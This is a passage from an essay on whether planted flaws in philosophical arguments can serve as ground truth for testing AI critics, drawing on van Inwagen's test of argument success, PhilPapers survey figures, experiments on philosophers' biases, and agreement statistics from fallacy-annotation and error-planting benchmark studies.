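On this test, a critic can't establish a flaw just by observing that someone rejects a premise. Hanna (2014) explains in *Philosophical success* that a debater may rely on claims the opponent denies. The opponent can't just reply that this begs the question, but has to give the audience a reason to doubt those claims. Similarly, a critic that objects to the strong principle must explain why an undecided reader should hesitate to accept it, not merely point out that Arthur would deny it.

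The test is hard to apply. Hu mentions the worry that real people cannot know how an ideal audience would react. The audience also belongs to a particular time and culture. Van Inwagen allows that an argument for the infinity of space might have convinced ideal agnostics in the eighteenth century but not today, so a label based on his test could become outdated.

### Whether any philosophical argument succeeds

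Van Inwagen thinks that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis passes his test. He counts the thesis that free will is incompatible with determinism as substantive, but the thesis that knowledge is not simply justified true belief as minor. Graham Oppy similarly finds no argument for or against the existence of God powerful enough to change the minds of reasonable participants in the debate.

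Van Inwagen's treatment of the argument from evil, which infers from the evil in the world that God does not exist, shows that an opponent can answer an argument without proving a premise false. The theist tells a story in which God has good reasons for allowing evil, but does not have to prove it. If agnostics think the story might well be true given that God exists, then for all they know a premise of the atheist's argument is false, and they remain agnostics.

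An opponent of Singer could use the same strategy against line 3 by describing a tailor for whom dressing well is a matter of self-respect and loyalty to his craft. If the agnostics could not rule out that dressing well is morally significant in his case, they would not accept line 3 as it stands.

Testing a critic with planted flaws also requires clean controls, which are unflawed arguments used to measure how often the critic raises false alarms. If every argument that fails to convert ideal agnostics is flawed, and van Inwagen is right, then Singer's argument was flawed before anyone altered it, as was every other argument for a substantive thesis. There would be no clean controls, so a critic that rejected every argument would never be wrong.

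David Lewis was almost as pessimistic about refutation. *Knockdown Arguments* (Ballantyne 2013) quotes his remark that philosophical theories are "never refuted conclusively", or hardly ever, with Gödel and Gettier as possible exceptions. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms of a suitable kind can settle every question of arithmetic. Edmund Gettier described people who have justified true beliefs but don't seem to have knowledge, because their beliefs are true only by luck. If Lewis was right, a tamperer can rarely plant a philosophical theory in an essay and correctly mark it as conclusively refuted.

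In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) suggests that philosophical arguments tend to produce more sophisticated disagreement instead of agreement. His explanation is that most arguments for strong conclusions have a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much. Philosophers who meet an argument against their view sometimes work backwards from the conclusion to see which premise they must reject, and then reject it. This may commit them to surprising claims, but they can usually accept those.

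Chalmers calls an argument decisive if it uses only premises and inferences that the community regards as undeniable, or as deniable only by accepting severe drawbacks. He finds few decisive arguments in philosophy, and they mostly support negative claims, such as Gettier's claim that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. If philosophers so often deny premises, a critic's denial of Singer's principle mainly shows the critic's own position on that principle.

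It doesn't follow that all these arguments fail. Chalmers notes that human philosophers are too far from ideal for their disagreements to show what ideal agnostics would think. He also describes a more modest virtue, dialectical power, which an argument has when its premises have support that doesn't rest on considerations too close to the conclusion. Such an argument may move an undecided reader even though a committed opponent denies a premise. Chalmers reports that many philosophers can agree on whether an argument is good in this sense while disagreeing about whether it is ultimately persuasive. Unlike the tamperer's premise about a duty to give, Singer's principle has this kind of support, from the example of the child in the pond.

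Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly object to the test itself. As Hu presents their objection, an obviously valid argument from generally known premises to a substantive conclusion would be a perfect example of a successful argument. But ideal reasoners already believe whatever follows from what they know, so they would have accepted the conclusion before hearing the argument. There could be no ideal agnostics about the conclusion, and the test would wrongly count the argument as a failure.

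Hu replies that someone can know two things without considering them together. I may know that flowers are the reproductive structures of plants, and that people send flowers to graves, without having noticed that people send reproductive structures to graves. An argument can succeed by bringing the premises together. McGrath and Kelly could answer that agnostics with unlimited time and patience would work through all the combinations. Hu suggests giving them the extra time and patience only when the debate begins. This may rescue the definition, but it makes the ideal audience look designed to fit the desired result.

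Others would lower the standard. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, find it puzzling that van Inwagen rejects stricter tests as too demanding when, on his own account, no substantive argument passes his test either. They suggest that an argument may succeed by making a neutral agnostic somewhat more inclined to accept its conclusion. Hanna observes that van Inwagen never specifies how much evidence the agnostics should require. Van Inwagen often compares them to a criminal jury, which must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, but Hanna thinks a weaker standard may be enough, such as showing that the conclusion is substantially more likely true than not. David Alexander adds that, on van Inwagen's account, every agnostic about a philosophical thesis would remain agnostic forever.

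A graded standard suits planted flaws better. The original doesn't have to change anyone's mind if it gives a neutral reader more reason to accept the conclusion than the altered version does. Singer's argument could then serve as a control for the version that assumes a duty to give. Researchers could ask undecided people to read both versions and report how far each one persuaded them. But readers make mistakes, and a bad argument that is fluently written might persuade them more than a careful, good one.

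Ballantyne defends the possibility of much stronger arguments. He calls an argument knockdown if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt that they did, would be strongly irrational not to accept it. Philosophers might disagree about such an argument because they misunderstood it or were biased, so their disagreement does not prove that knockdown arguments don't exist.

He also argues that if there are knockdown arguments in history or geology, there must be some in philosophy. For example, it is an established fact that the pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, and this seems to entail the philosophical thesis that the world did not come into existence five minutes ago. Keller (2015), in *On Knockdown Arguments*, replies that an argument may be knockdown in its own field and yet beg the question when someone uses it for a philosophical conclusion. Someone who seriously doubts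 that the past is real is unlikely to accept Peterson's date of birth as evidence.

Even if Ballantyne wins this exchange, it doesn't help much with Singer. Facts about Bengal can show that people are starving there and that money would help them. But deriving a duty from these facts requires a moral premise, which philosophers can dispute without denying any of the facts.

### Agreement among experts

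For the last meaning, suppose the tamperer removes the limit from Singer's principle:

> 2. If an act would prevent something very bad, we ought to do it, whatever it sacrifices.

The conclusion still follows, but the new principle would require us to kill two people if that were the only way to save a third. Philosophers who disagree about Singer's own principle would probably all reject this one. If a researcher asks ten of them, requires at least nine to reject it, and all ten do, she can record a flaw without knowing which moral principle is correct. A critic can find the flaw from the text by thinking of the same counterexample.

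If she gave the panel Singer's strong principle instead, the vote might be six to four. Whether the principle counted as a flaw would depend on her threshold and whom she had invited. The four dissenters would agree that they had been outvoted, but that would give them no reason to accept the label. Surveys could measure how often philosophers split this way.

Even a unanimous panel shows only what its members think. In *Individualised Philosophical Success*, Cailes (2021) identifies an often unstated assumption in debates about philosophical progress, that successful arguments are publicly recognized as successful. Treating a panel's verdict as ground truth similarly assumes that experts recognize failed arguments as failures, and that they don't see failures where there are none.

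Ballantyne gives reasons to doubt both. Experts may all accept a terrible argument because of a shared bias, or reject a good one by mistake. They may also reason well from the available evidence and still be wrong. Before Einstein's 1905 work, the best physicists agreed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, which does not exist. A panel of them would have marked a denial of the ether as a flaw.

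If researchers required a large panel to be unanimous, a single dissenter could remove a label. Van Inwagen once thought there was a compelling argument for Church's thesis, a claim about which functions are computable. Ballantyne quotes him recalling that he changed his mind when he learned that one authority, László Kalmár, had doubts. Researchers who deferred this much to a dissenter could label extreme principles like the one above, but hardly any premise that philosophers actually argue about.

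### False, unsupported, or presented as settled

A critic who calls a premise "questionable" may mean that the premise is false, that the text gives no support for it, or that the author has presented a disputed claim as settled. Researchers should record these objections separately because they need different evidence.

A tamperer could plant an unsupported premise by deleting the example of the child in the pond and everything else Singer offers in defence of his principle. People on both sides could confirm that the essay now gives no reason for line 2, and a critic could see this from the text. But every argument leaves some premise unsupported. Singer gives no argument for line 1 either, and says that those who disagree need read no further. A lack of support is a flaw only if the intended readers could reasonably ask for some, so the label again depends on the audience.

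To present a disputed premise as settled, the tamperer could put a sentence in front of the strong principle:

> No philosopher today seriously disputes the following principle.

This sentence is false if even one philosopher seriously disputes the principle. Singer thinks the principle is true, but he has answered Arthur's objections to it, so he could not honestly accept the sentence, and neither could Arthur. They can therefore agree on the flaw while still disagreeing about the principle.

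In *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*, Daly describes a similar agreement. Philosophers have come to recognize many views as viable, including some that are inconsistent with each other, without agreeing on which is correct. A label of this kind requires only agreement about viability.

Unlike the tamperer, most authors assert the premise without claiming that everyone agrees with it. Ballantyne notes that philosophers often write as though they had proved their conclusions, and that van Inwagen admits he finds it virtually impossible to write otherwise. If every confident assertion of a disputed premise counted as a flaw, nearly every philosophy paper would have one. Singer's "surely undeniable" is a borderline case, since he may have been expressing his own confidence rather than claiming that other philosophers agreed.

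An author may also have good reason to treat a disputed claim as settled. Chalmers holds that he would still know he was conscious however many of his peers denied that consciousness exists. He could therefore use the existence of consciousness as a premise while knowing that they disagreed. The label should cover only false statements about agreement and arguments that rely on them, such as "nobody denies this principle, so it needs no defence".

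A critic who doesn't know the literature could not find even this flaw from the sentence alone. The tamperer can solve this by having the essay describe Arthur's objection on an earlier page and call it serious. The later claim that no philosopher seriously disputes the principle then contradicts the earlier page, and a critic can find the flaw by comparing the two.

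## Surveys and experiments on how philosophers judge arguments

A panel's vote can certify a flaw only where philosophers agree. Surveys show that they disagree widely about the conclusions of famous arguments. That alone need not undermine flaw labels, because people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree that an argument for it has a gap. A more serious problem would arise if philosophers' beliefs about the conclusion affected whether they saw the gap, and a few experiments bear on whether this happens.

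### How much philosophers agree

The best figures come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023). Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, about four fifths of them working in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Everyone answered 40 main questions and at least 10 of 60 additional ones. They could accept an answer, lean toward it, combine several answers or write in their own.

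Some of the questions are about premises or conclusions of well-known arguments. Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Physicalists hold that the mind is wholly physical. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Fine-tuning is the apparent fact that the constants of physics fall within the narrow range that allows life, and some philosophers explain it by design.

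The table shows the share of philosophers who accepted or leaned toward each answer. The last two columns leave out people who chose none of the listed answers, so both can be higher than the overall figure.

| Question | Answer | All respondents | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism | 59.2% | – | – |
| Mind | Physicalism | 51.9% | 66.6% | 60.8% |
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 32.1% | 48.7% | 37.2% |
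| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | 31.2% | 22.7% | 46.1% |
| God | Theism | 18.9% | 77.8% | 17.0% |
| Fine-tuning | Design | 17.3% | 73.7% | 12.5% |

For free will, Bourget and Chalmers list no significant difference between specialists and others.

Newcomb's problem shows that a panel's judgment of a premise can depend heavily on who its members are. You can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. The usual argument for taking both is that the contents are already fixed, so you will get $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. Suppose a tamperer inserts the premise that you should take only the closed box. Among philosophers outside decision theory who picked one of the listed answers, almost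 half would accept that premise, while fewer than a quarter of decision theorists would.

In the philosophy of religion, the majority view among specialists is the opposite of the majority view among philosophers in general. Specialists know the arguments best, which is a reason to prefer their judgment, but Bourget and Chalmers point out that people may specialize in a field because of views they already hold. Theists, for example, may be more likely to take up the philosophy of religion. We can't tell from the survey how much of the difference arises this way, or whether the specialists are closer to the truth.

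The more popular view can also change. In 2009, 41.0% of philosophers in comparable departments thought aesthetic value was objective and 34.5% thought it was subjective. By 2020, the subjective view was very slightly ahead. A label based on the more popular view would have reversed in eleven years, although nobody had discovered that the original label was wrong.

The respondents were not a random sample. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as likely as average to take part, and women were about three quarters as likely as average. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for specialization and gender, few results moved by more than three percentage points. They could not correct for differences they had no data on, and most respondents worked in the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy dominant in English-speaking departments.

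### Premises that nearly everyone accepts

If a researcher required nine in ten philosophers to accept a claim before labelling its denial a flaw, only one listed answer in the whole survey would qualify, namely that some adult humans are conscious. Of the respondents, 95.1% accepted this and only two people rejected it. The wording still matters, since 46 respondents favoured eliminativism about consciousness, roughly the view that consciousness does not exist.

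A tamperer could safely write that no adult human is conscious, but a critic would learn little from catching the error. A lower threshold for agreement allows more interesting premises, but also more dissent. For example, 81.7% of surveyed philosophers said that first-trimester abortion is permissible in the absence of special circumstances, and 13.1% said that it is not. About four fifths accepted that an external world exists and that we can know about it.

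Even a claim that hardly anyone accepts can be a poor choice for a planted flaw. Only 4.6% of respondents accepted David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are concrete, meaning that the ways things could have been are real universes like ours. A panel would probably vote this down by a large margin, yet philosophers still take Lewis's arguments for it seriously. A critic trained on that vote would learn to object to an unpopular view whether or not the essay defended it well.

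An essay that contradicts itself looks clearly flawed whichever disputed premises one accepts. Yet in the survey, 12.4% of respondents said that some contradictions are actually true, and only 71.4% called true contradictions impossible. The correction for specialization and gender lowered the second figure by almost ten points, the largest change in the survey. Philosophers who accept true contradictions usually have special cases in mind, such as the sentence "this sentence is false". They would still object to an essay on famine relief which says that distance both does and does not weaken our duties.

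Similarly, only 54.3% of specialists in logic favoured classical logic, the standard system, compared with 73.2% of other philosophers. Most of its rivals accept fewer inferences, so their defenders will usually agree that a step is invalid if a classical countermodel shows it. But they may also reject a classically valid step, so a clean control can be more open to dispute than a planted gap.

### Where an argument fails

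Surveys mostly ask philosophers what they believe, not which step of an argument they reject. Most compatibilists will reject the conclusion of the free will argument, so they must reject at least one of its two premises, but the survey doesn't show which. The 59.2% figure therefore can't justify labeling either premise as flawed.

One question does come close to asking where an argument fails. It concerns the exact physical copy of a conscious person that is not conscious, which philosophers call a zombie. Some of them use zombies to argue against physicalism:

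1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

In the survey, 16.4% of respondents called zombies inconceivable, which commits them to rejecting line 1. 36.5% called them conceivable but not possible, which commits them to rejecting line 2, and 24.4% called them possible. The rest gave some other answer.

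So slightly more than half of the respondents thought the argument goes wrong in one of its first two lines, but neither line had a majority against it. If a researcher recorded line 2 as the flaw, a critic that objected to line 1 would be marked as having missed it, even though about a sixth of the profession shares its objection. That objection is more common among specialists. Excluding other answers, 27.1% of philosophers of mind called zombies inconceivable, compared with 19.6% of other philosophers. Philosophers can therefore agree that an argument fails but disagree about where, while a researcher who plants a flaw has to specify its location.

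### Arguments for and against God

Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion and theologians to rate arguments about God from very weak to very strong. The arguments included the argument from beauty, which is for God's existence, and the argument from evil, which is against it. Theists rated the arguments for God more highly than atheists did, and the arguments against God less highly. De Cruz and Johan De Smedt published another study of such ratings in 2016. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) describes the evidence as a correlation.

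Bias is only one possible explanation. Some participants may have become theists because they found the arguments for God strong. Tobia (2016), in *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?*, suggests another explanation. De Cruz's participants saw only the names of the arguments, so they may have rated different versions of them, with theists recalling the best version of each argument for God and atheists recalling a worse one.

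Ratings of strength should also depend partly on belief in the conclusion. If I think the conclusion of a valid argument is false, consistency requires me to think that at least one of its premises is false. An atheist who gives a valid argument for God's existence a low rating may therefore be reasoning well. But belief in God should not affect judgments about whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

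Tobia therefore wrote out two arguments in full and asked about validity as well as strength. The first is a version of Alvin Plantinga's modal ontological argument, which reasons from the possibility of God to God's existence:

1. Whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.
2. A being is maximally great if and only if, necessarily, it exists and is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good.
3. It is possible that there is a maximally great being.
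4. So, necessarily, there is a maximally great being.
5. So there is a maximally great being.

The second argument has the same lines 1 and 2, but its line 3 is that it is possible that there is no maximally great being. Its conclusion is that there is none.

Both arguments are valid on the standard reading of line 1. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and a maximally great being would have to exist in every possible world. So if one world contains such a being, every world does, including ours. But if any world lacks one, no being has the required qualities in every world, and so none is maximally great. The two versions of line 3 cannot both be true. Philosophers disagree about which is false, but they can judge whether each argument is valid without settling that.

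Tobia recruited 64 people with a background in philosophy or theology through a blog on the philosophy of religion. Each read the argument for God and the argument against God in random order. Among the theists, 88% called the argument for God valid, but only 65% called the argument against valid. On a ten-point scale of strength, theists rated the argument for God 2.4 points higher on average than the argument against. Agnostics rated it 0.4 points higher, and atheists 1.2 points lower.

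The difference in strength is weak evidence of bias, for the reason given above. The difference in validity is more troubling, although belief in God may not fully explain it. Line 1 leads directly from the possibility of a maximally great being to its necessity. To follow the argument against God, readers have to apply the same rule in reverse, which may have made its validity harder for everyone to see. Tobia found no significant gap among agnostics and atheists, but there were only about ten of each, so the study could easily have missed one. The study also cannot reliably show that theists were more affected than other people.

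Whatever the cause, about a third of the trained theists called a valid argument invalid. If they had served as a panel that needed nine in ten to agree, they would not have certified either argument as valid. A proof in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, would have settled whether each argument was valid.

### Order, framing and expertise

When philosophers attack a premise with a case, such as the woman with the device in her brain, their judgment of the case can depend on what they read just before it.

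In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012), professional philosophers and two comparison groups judged pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups', and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% of them endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. This result matters for flaw labels because such principles often serve as premises.

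Defenders of philosophical expertise reply that people trained to think about such cases should be less easily swayed. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) explain that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are better than other people's, not merely different. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz 2011) tested the defence in the free will debate and found that experts' judgments still varied with their personality.

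Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested philosophers under conditions more favorable to expertise. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it. Half of the participants read Drop instead of Push. In Drop, someone can pull a lever to drop the victim onto the track.

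Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch as morally equivalent when Switch came first, and 45% did so when Push came first. Half of the participants had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effect was no smaller among them. Nor was it smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated their two cases as equivalent when Switch came first and 56% when it came second.

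The participants also read about a disaster and chose between a safe programme and a risky one. The expected number of deaths was the same under both. 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the options were described by how many people would die, and 32% chose it when the same options were described by how many would be saved.

The earlier finding about moral principles did not replicate as well. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their views on another principle, about harming people face to face, did depend on whether they had read Push or Drop. The evidence that irrelevant factors change philosophers' views is therefore stronger for judgments about cases than for general principles.

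The PhilPapers Survey found the trolley effect again. Among philosophers who opposed pushing the man off the footbridge, 83.6% of those who answered the trolley question first would divert the trolley, compared with 67.1% of those who answered the footbridge question first. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no significant order effects. They suggest that effects as strong as the trolley one may be the exception.

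Later work on framing is also mixed. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Across all five, the changes in wording affected both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. When each effect was analysed separately, only the choice between safe and risky programmes clearly affected philosophers. Laypeople were also affected by whether a question mentioned the five swimmers an act would save from a shark or the fisherman it would kill. Philosophers may be less susceptible to this effect, though Wiegmann acknowledges that the result for laypeople would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

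A defender of expertise can also object that philosophers normally compare a case with others, read replies and revise their first reaction. That is a fair description of published philosophy, but annotators who label hundreds of short passages work more like the participants in these experiments. If they see an argument just before its corrupted version, their judgment of one may affect their judgment of the other. Researchers can vary the order to measure this effect, but averaging over both orders does not show which judgment was right.

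### Referees and graders

Journal referees and graders of philosophy essays read whole arguments and often write down which step they think fails. Agreement among them would therefore be more useful for labeling flaws than agreement about free will or trolleys, but only if they agreed about the step rather than just the verdict or grade. Two referees may both reject a paper that defends the free will argument, one because she denies its first premise and the other because he denies its second. Conversely, two graders may notice the same missing premise, but one may treat it as a serious gap and the other as a harmless omission.

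A useful study would give several referees the same paper and ask each, before they confer, to mark the first step they reject. Each would also say whether they think a premise is false, or unsupported, or that the next line doesn't follow from it. They would then say whether they accept the paper's conclusion, so that researchers could check whether those who reject it find more gaps in the reasoning than those who accept it.

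## Annotation studies of agreement on fallacies

Computational linguists have run studies much like the one just proposed for referees, in which several people read the same arguments and mark their flaws. The texts are mostly news comments, political debates, quiz questions and claims about science, not philosophy, and most are only a few sentences long. The results still help to distinguish three kinds of disagreement, about whether an argument has a flaw, where the flaw is, and which type it is.

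### Correcting for chance

Two people who label arguments at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose Maria and Tom label the same 100 arguments.

| | Tom: flawed | Tom: not flawed | Total |
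|---|---|---|---|
| Maria: flawed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Maria: not flawed | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Maria and Tom agree on 70 of the 100 arguments, so p_o is 0.70. Maria calls 50% of the arguments flawed and Tom calls 60% flawed. If their labels were unrelated, both would choose "flawed" for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the arguments and "not flawed" for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

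Krippendorff's alpha, which the CriticGPT researchers used, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. To calculate D_e, researchers pool everyone's labels instead of keeping separate rates for Maria and Tom. Alpha for this table is also about 0.40. Unlike kappa, alpha works with any number of annotators, items that some annotators skipped, and ratings where some disagreements are larger than others.

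When a label is rare, both measures can be low even if the annotators agree on most items. Suppose Maria and Tom now read 100 careful essays. Both flag the same 2, each flags 4 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 90. They agree on 92% of the essays, but kappa and alpha are only 0.29, because two people who each flag 6% of essays would agree on about 89% by chance. A single label can also change the result substantially. If Tom flagged one more of the essays that Maria flagged, kappa would rise to 0.42.

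In *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), annotators sorting claims about climate change used one label 12 times, but no two of them used it on the same claim. Alpha for that label was −0.003, slightly worse than chance, even though the annotators all agreed that it did not apply to the other claims.

Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less affected by a very common label. For the 100 essays, AC1 is 0.91. Both 0.29 and 0.91 are calculated correctly. Maria and Tom nearly always pass the same essays, which keeps AC1 high, but they seldom flag the same ones. Agreement on the flagged essays matters more for certifying flaws, and the raw counts show the problem most clearly. Of the ten essays that either of them flagged, both flagged two.

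In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026), two annotators sorted 183 texts that four fallacy datasets classify as free of fallacies. They agreed on 86.3% of the texts (kappa 0.74, AC1 0.82). But one category was for valid arguments that use the same pattern of reasoning as a fallacy, such as citing a genuine expert. Agreement on that category was only 0.50, excluding texts that neither annotator put in it.

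After discussing their differences, the annotators placed 3 of the 183 texts in that category. Most of the rest contained no argument or made a different kind of argument. These datasets therefore have hardly any unflawed arguments that resemble the flawed ones, which affects what detectors learn from them.

### Whether, where and which type

Most studies before 2025 found moderate agreement, and less when the annotators' task was harder. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) collects the figures. Kappa was 0.79 when crowd workers only had to spot personal attacks in online discussions, and 0.515 when annotators looked for eight fallacies on Reddit, one at a time. For fallacies in American political debates, alpha ranged from 0.46 to 0.60.

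The lowest figure comes from a study in which annotators marked the exact passages where news articles used propaganda techniques. The study measured agreement with gamma, which allows for marked passages that overlap only partly. Gamma was 0.26 at first. It rose to 0.60 after the annotators discussed and reconciled their differences, so the second figure is not evidence of independent agreement.

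Two datasets from 2024 have almost the same alpha, but their annotators answered different questions. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) covers false health claims that cite a real publication. Three master's students, two in biology and one in linguistics, used fact-checkers' articles to reconstruct the bad steps between the publication and the claim. In one example, a study found that the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus hinders DNA repair, and someone concluded that COVID-19 vaccines do the same. The unstated step is that the vaccine's spike protein behaves like the virus's.

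On average, each student found 72.5% of the bad steps in the final version of an argument. The researchers built that version from the students' own findings, so the percentage leaves out any step that all three students missed. For steps that at least two students found, agreement on the type of fallacy had an alpha of 0.52. The students did not have to decide whether the claims were misleading, because fact-checkers had already done so.

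Much of the disagreement about fallacy type was harmless because annotators had found the same gap and described it differently. For example, one student might say that the argument about vaccines treats two different proteins as equivalent, and another that it uses "spike protein" ambiguously. Glockner and colleagues therefore let annotators list interchangeable fallacies, and the 435 bad steps in the dataset have 550 labels in total.

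In *Flee the Flaw* (Robbani, Reisert and colleagues, 2024), two specialists in argumentation read 400 short arguments, each labelled with its type of fallacy, and chose one of five templates to describe how the fallacy worked. For example, a student warns others against advanced courses because one class hurt her grades, and the template describes her as generalizing from one class to all advanced courses. Agreement (alpha) averaged 0.54, but was only 0.36 for generalizations like this one. In 60% of the disagreements about generalizations, one annotator picked a template and the other said that none fitted.

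This alpha shows that people can often describe a fallacy in the same way when told which one to look for, but not that they would have found it themselves or agreed that it was there. The annotators thought some of the arguments contained a different fallacy from the one named.

Helwe and colleagues asked four people to mark the fallacies in 20 texts, choosing from more than 20 types, and compared the results with their own labels. The average F1 score was 0.749 for whether a passage was fallacious, 0.352 for the broad category of fallacy (emotion, credibility or logic), and 0.186 for the specific type.

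With fewer types to choose from, the main difficulty can be deciding whether there is a fallacy at all. Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024), in *COCOLOFA*, asked two experts with doctorates in linguistics to label 237 comments on news articles, using eight fallacy types. Most of their disagreements were about whether a comment was fallacious, not about the type. Their kappa was 0.68 for slippery slopes but 0.28 for the label "no fallacy".

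One commenter on abortion law argued that the majority's voice should guide lawmakers because that is what democracy is about. Both experts recognized an appeal to authority. One called it a fallacy, while the other thought the commenter was legitimately explaining what "democracy" means. Philosophers might disagree in the same way over a premise about what responsibility means.

Researchers have more recently tried to find out how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness. For *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025), Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli had two experts mark 20 types of fallacy in 1,440 Italian social media posts. The experts discussed their differences after each of five rounds. They corrected slips but kept both labels when they genuinely disagreed or found both readings plausible. The work took about 380 hours.

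In the final dataset, agreement measured by gamma was 0.62 for the location of fallacies and 0.54 for their type. Agreement rose with discussion in every round but never went far above these levels, so some of the disagreement was probably not due to carelessness. The experts agreed least about cherry-picking (0.34), understandably, since a reader can recognize it only by knowing what evidence the writer left out.

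Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) deals with arguments that have an unstated premise or conclusion. Five annotators worked in different teams under the same guidelines, and alpha ranged from 0.218 for one batch of texts to 0.753 for another. The difference came mainly from who was on the team, not from the texts. A high alpha may therefore mean only that two or three annotators have similar habits, and another team could get a much lower alpha.

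In the batches with low agreement, the annotators often agreed that something was missing but not on whether it was a premise or the conclusion. Philosophers may face the same problem with a gap like the one in the altered free will argument.

Formal proof has not settled these disagreements either. In *ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models named the fallacies in 107 statements about climate change and explained their choices. Another model translated each explanation into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. More than 90% of the explanations passed the check, but only about 20% of the models' labels matched the human labels. Some mismatch was unavoidable, because the models gave roughly two labels per statement and most statements had only one human label.

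Passing the check proves very little about the statement itself. For example, a model might call the statement "There's very strange things going on on planet Earth right now" a faulty generalization because it draws a broad conclusion from vague evidence. The explanation passes in Lean because the model supplied both the rule that drawing such a conclusion is a faulty generalization and the claim that the statement fits it. A reader could still reply that the statement isn't an argument at all. Huang and colleagues accept that the check only shows that the label follows from what the model assumed.

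### Intended and perceived flaws

CoCoLoFa is especially relevant to planted flaws because its writers committed fallacies on purpose. Yeh and colleagues recruited 143 crowd workers to comment on news articles. They assigned most of them a fallacy to commit, gave them its definition, and let them ask GPT-4 for suggestions. The workers wrote 7,706 comments, each labelled with the fallacy its writer was assigned, if any.

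Some writers who were asked to commit a fallacy failed to do so. Two experts checked 237 comments and found 12 that looked like fallacies but were acceptable arguments. A writer asked to appeal to an authority can easily make this mistake by citing a real expert on the question, whose opinion is a good reason to believe a claim. The failure rate among planted fallacies must have been higher than 12 in 237, since some of the comments were supposed to be free of fallacies.

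In other comments, the experts saw a different fallacy from the one the writer had intended. Kappa between the assigned labels and the experts' labels was 0.83 and 0.69 for appeals to the majority, but 0.27 and 0.24 for false dilemmas. Yeh and colleagues ask whether the writer, the reader or someone else should decide what fallacy a text contains. They considered it too costly to check every comment. Leaving comments unchecked is reasonable for a large training set but riskier for a test, because a critic can lose marks for not reporting a flaw that the text doesn't contain.

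Having one model plant the flaws and another check them might lead to fewer failures. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to put 3,365 errors into 74 research papers. The checking model rejected edits that looked like typing errors. To accept an edit, it also had to find specific evidence that the edit was wrong, usually a contradictory passage elsewhere in the paper.

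One of the researchers then examined 40 of the edits that had passed, ten for each main type of error, and judged 33 to be real errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 ambiguous. Some of the doubtful edits had garbled a number, leaving a meaningless expression. Others had changed a claim about the evidence, but nothing in the paper clearly contradicted the new version. Nguyen and colleagues describe these claims as "unsupported rather than provably wrong", and a philosopher would say the same of many planted premises.

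With so small a sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 91%, rather than exactly 33 in 40. There was also only one auditor, who saw the model's explanation of each error before judging it and may have been inclined to accept it. False claims had the lowest rate, with 7 of 10 judged valid, and were also the most common type in the benchmark. If each type is weighted by how common it was, about 80% of the planted errors would be valid. A critic that found all the valid errors and ignored the rest would therefore score only about 80%.

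For comparison, the best reviewing system that Nguyen and colleagues tested found 71.6% of the planted errors, although it may have been right not to flag some of the others. The researchers also could not score its comments on unaltered passages without experts to check them.

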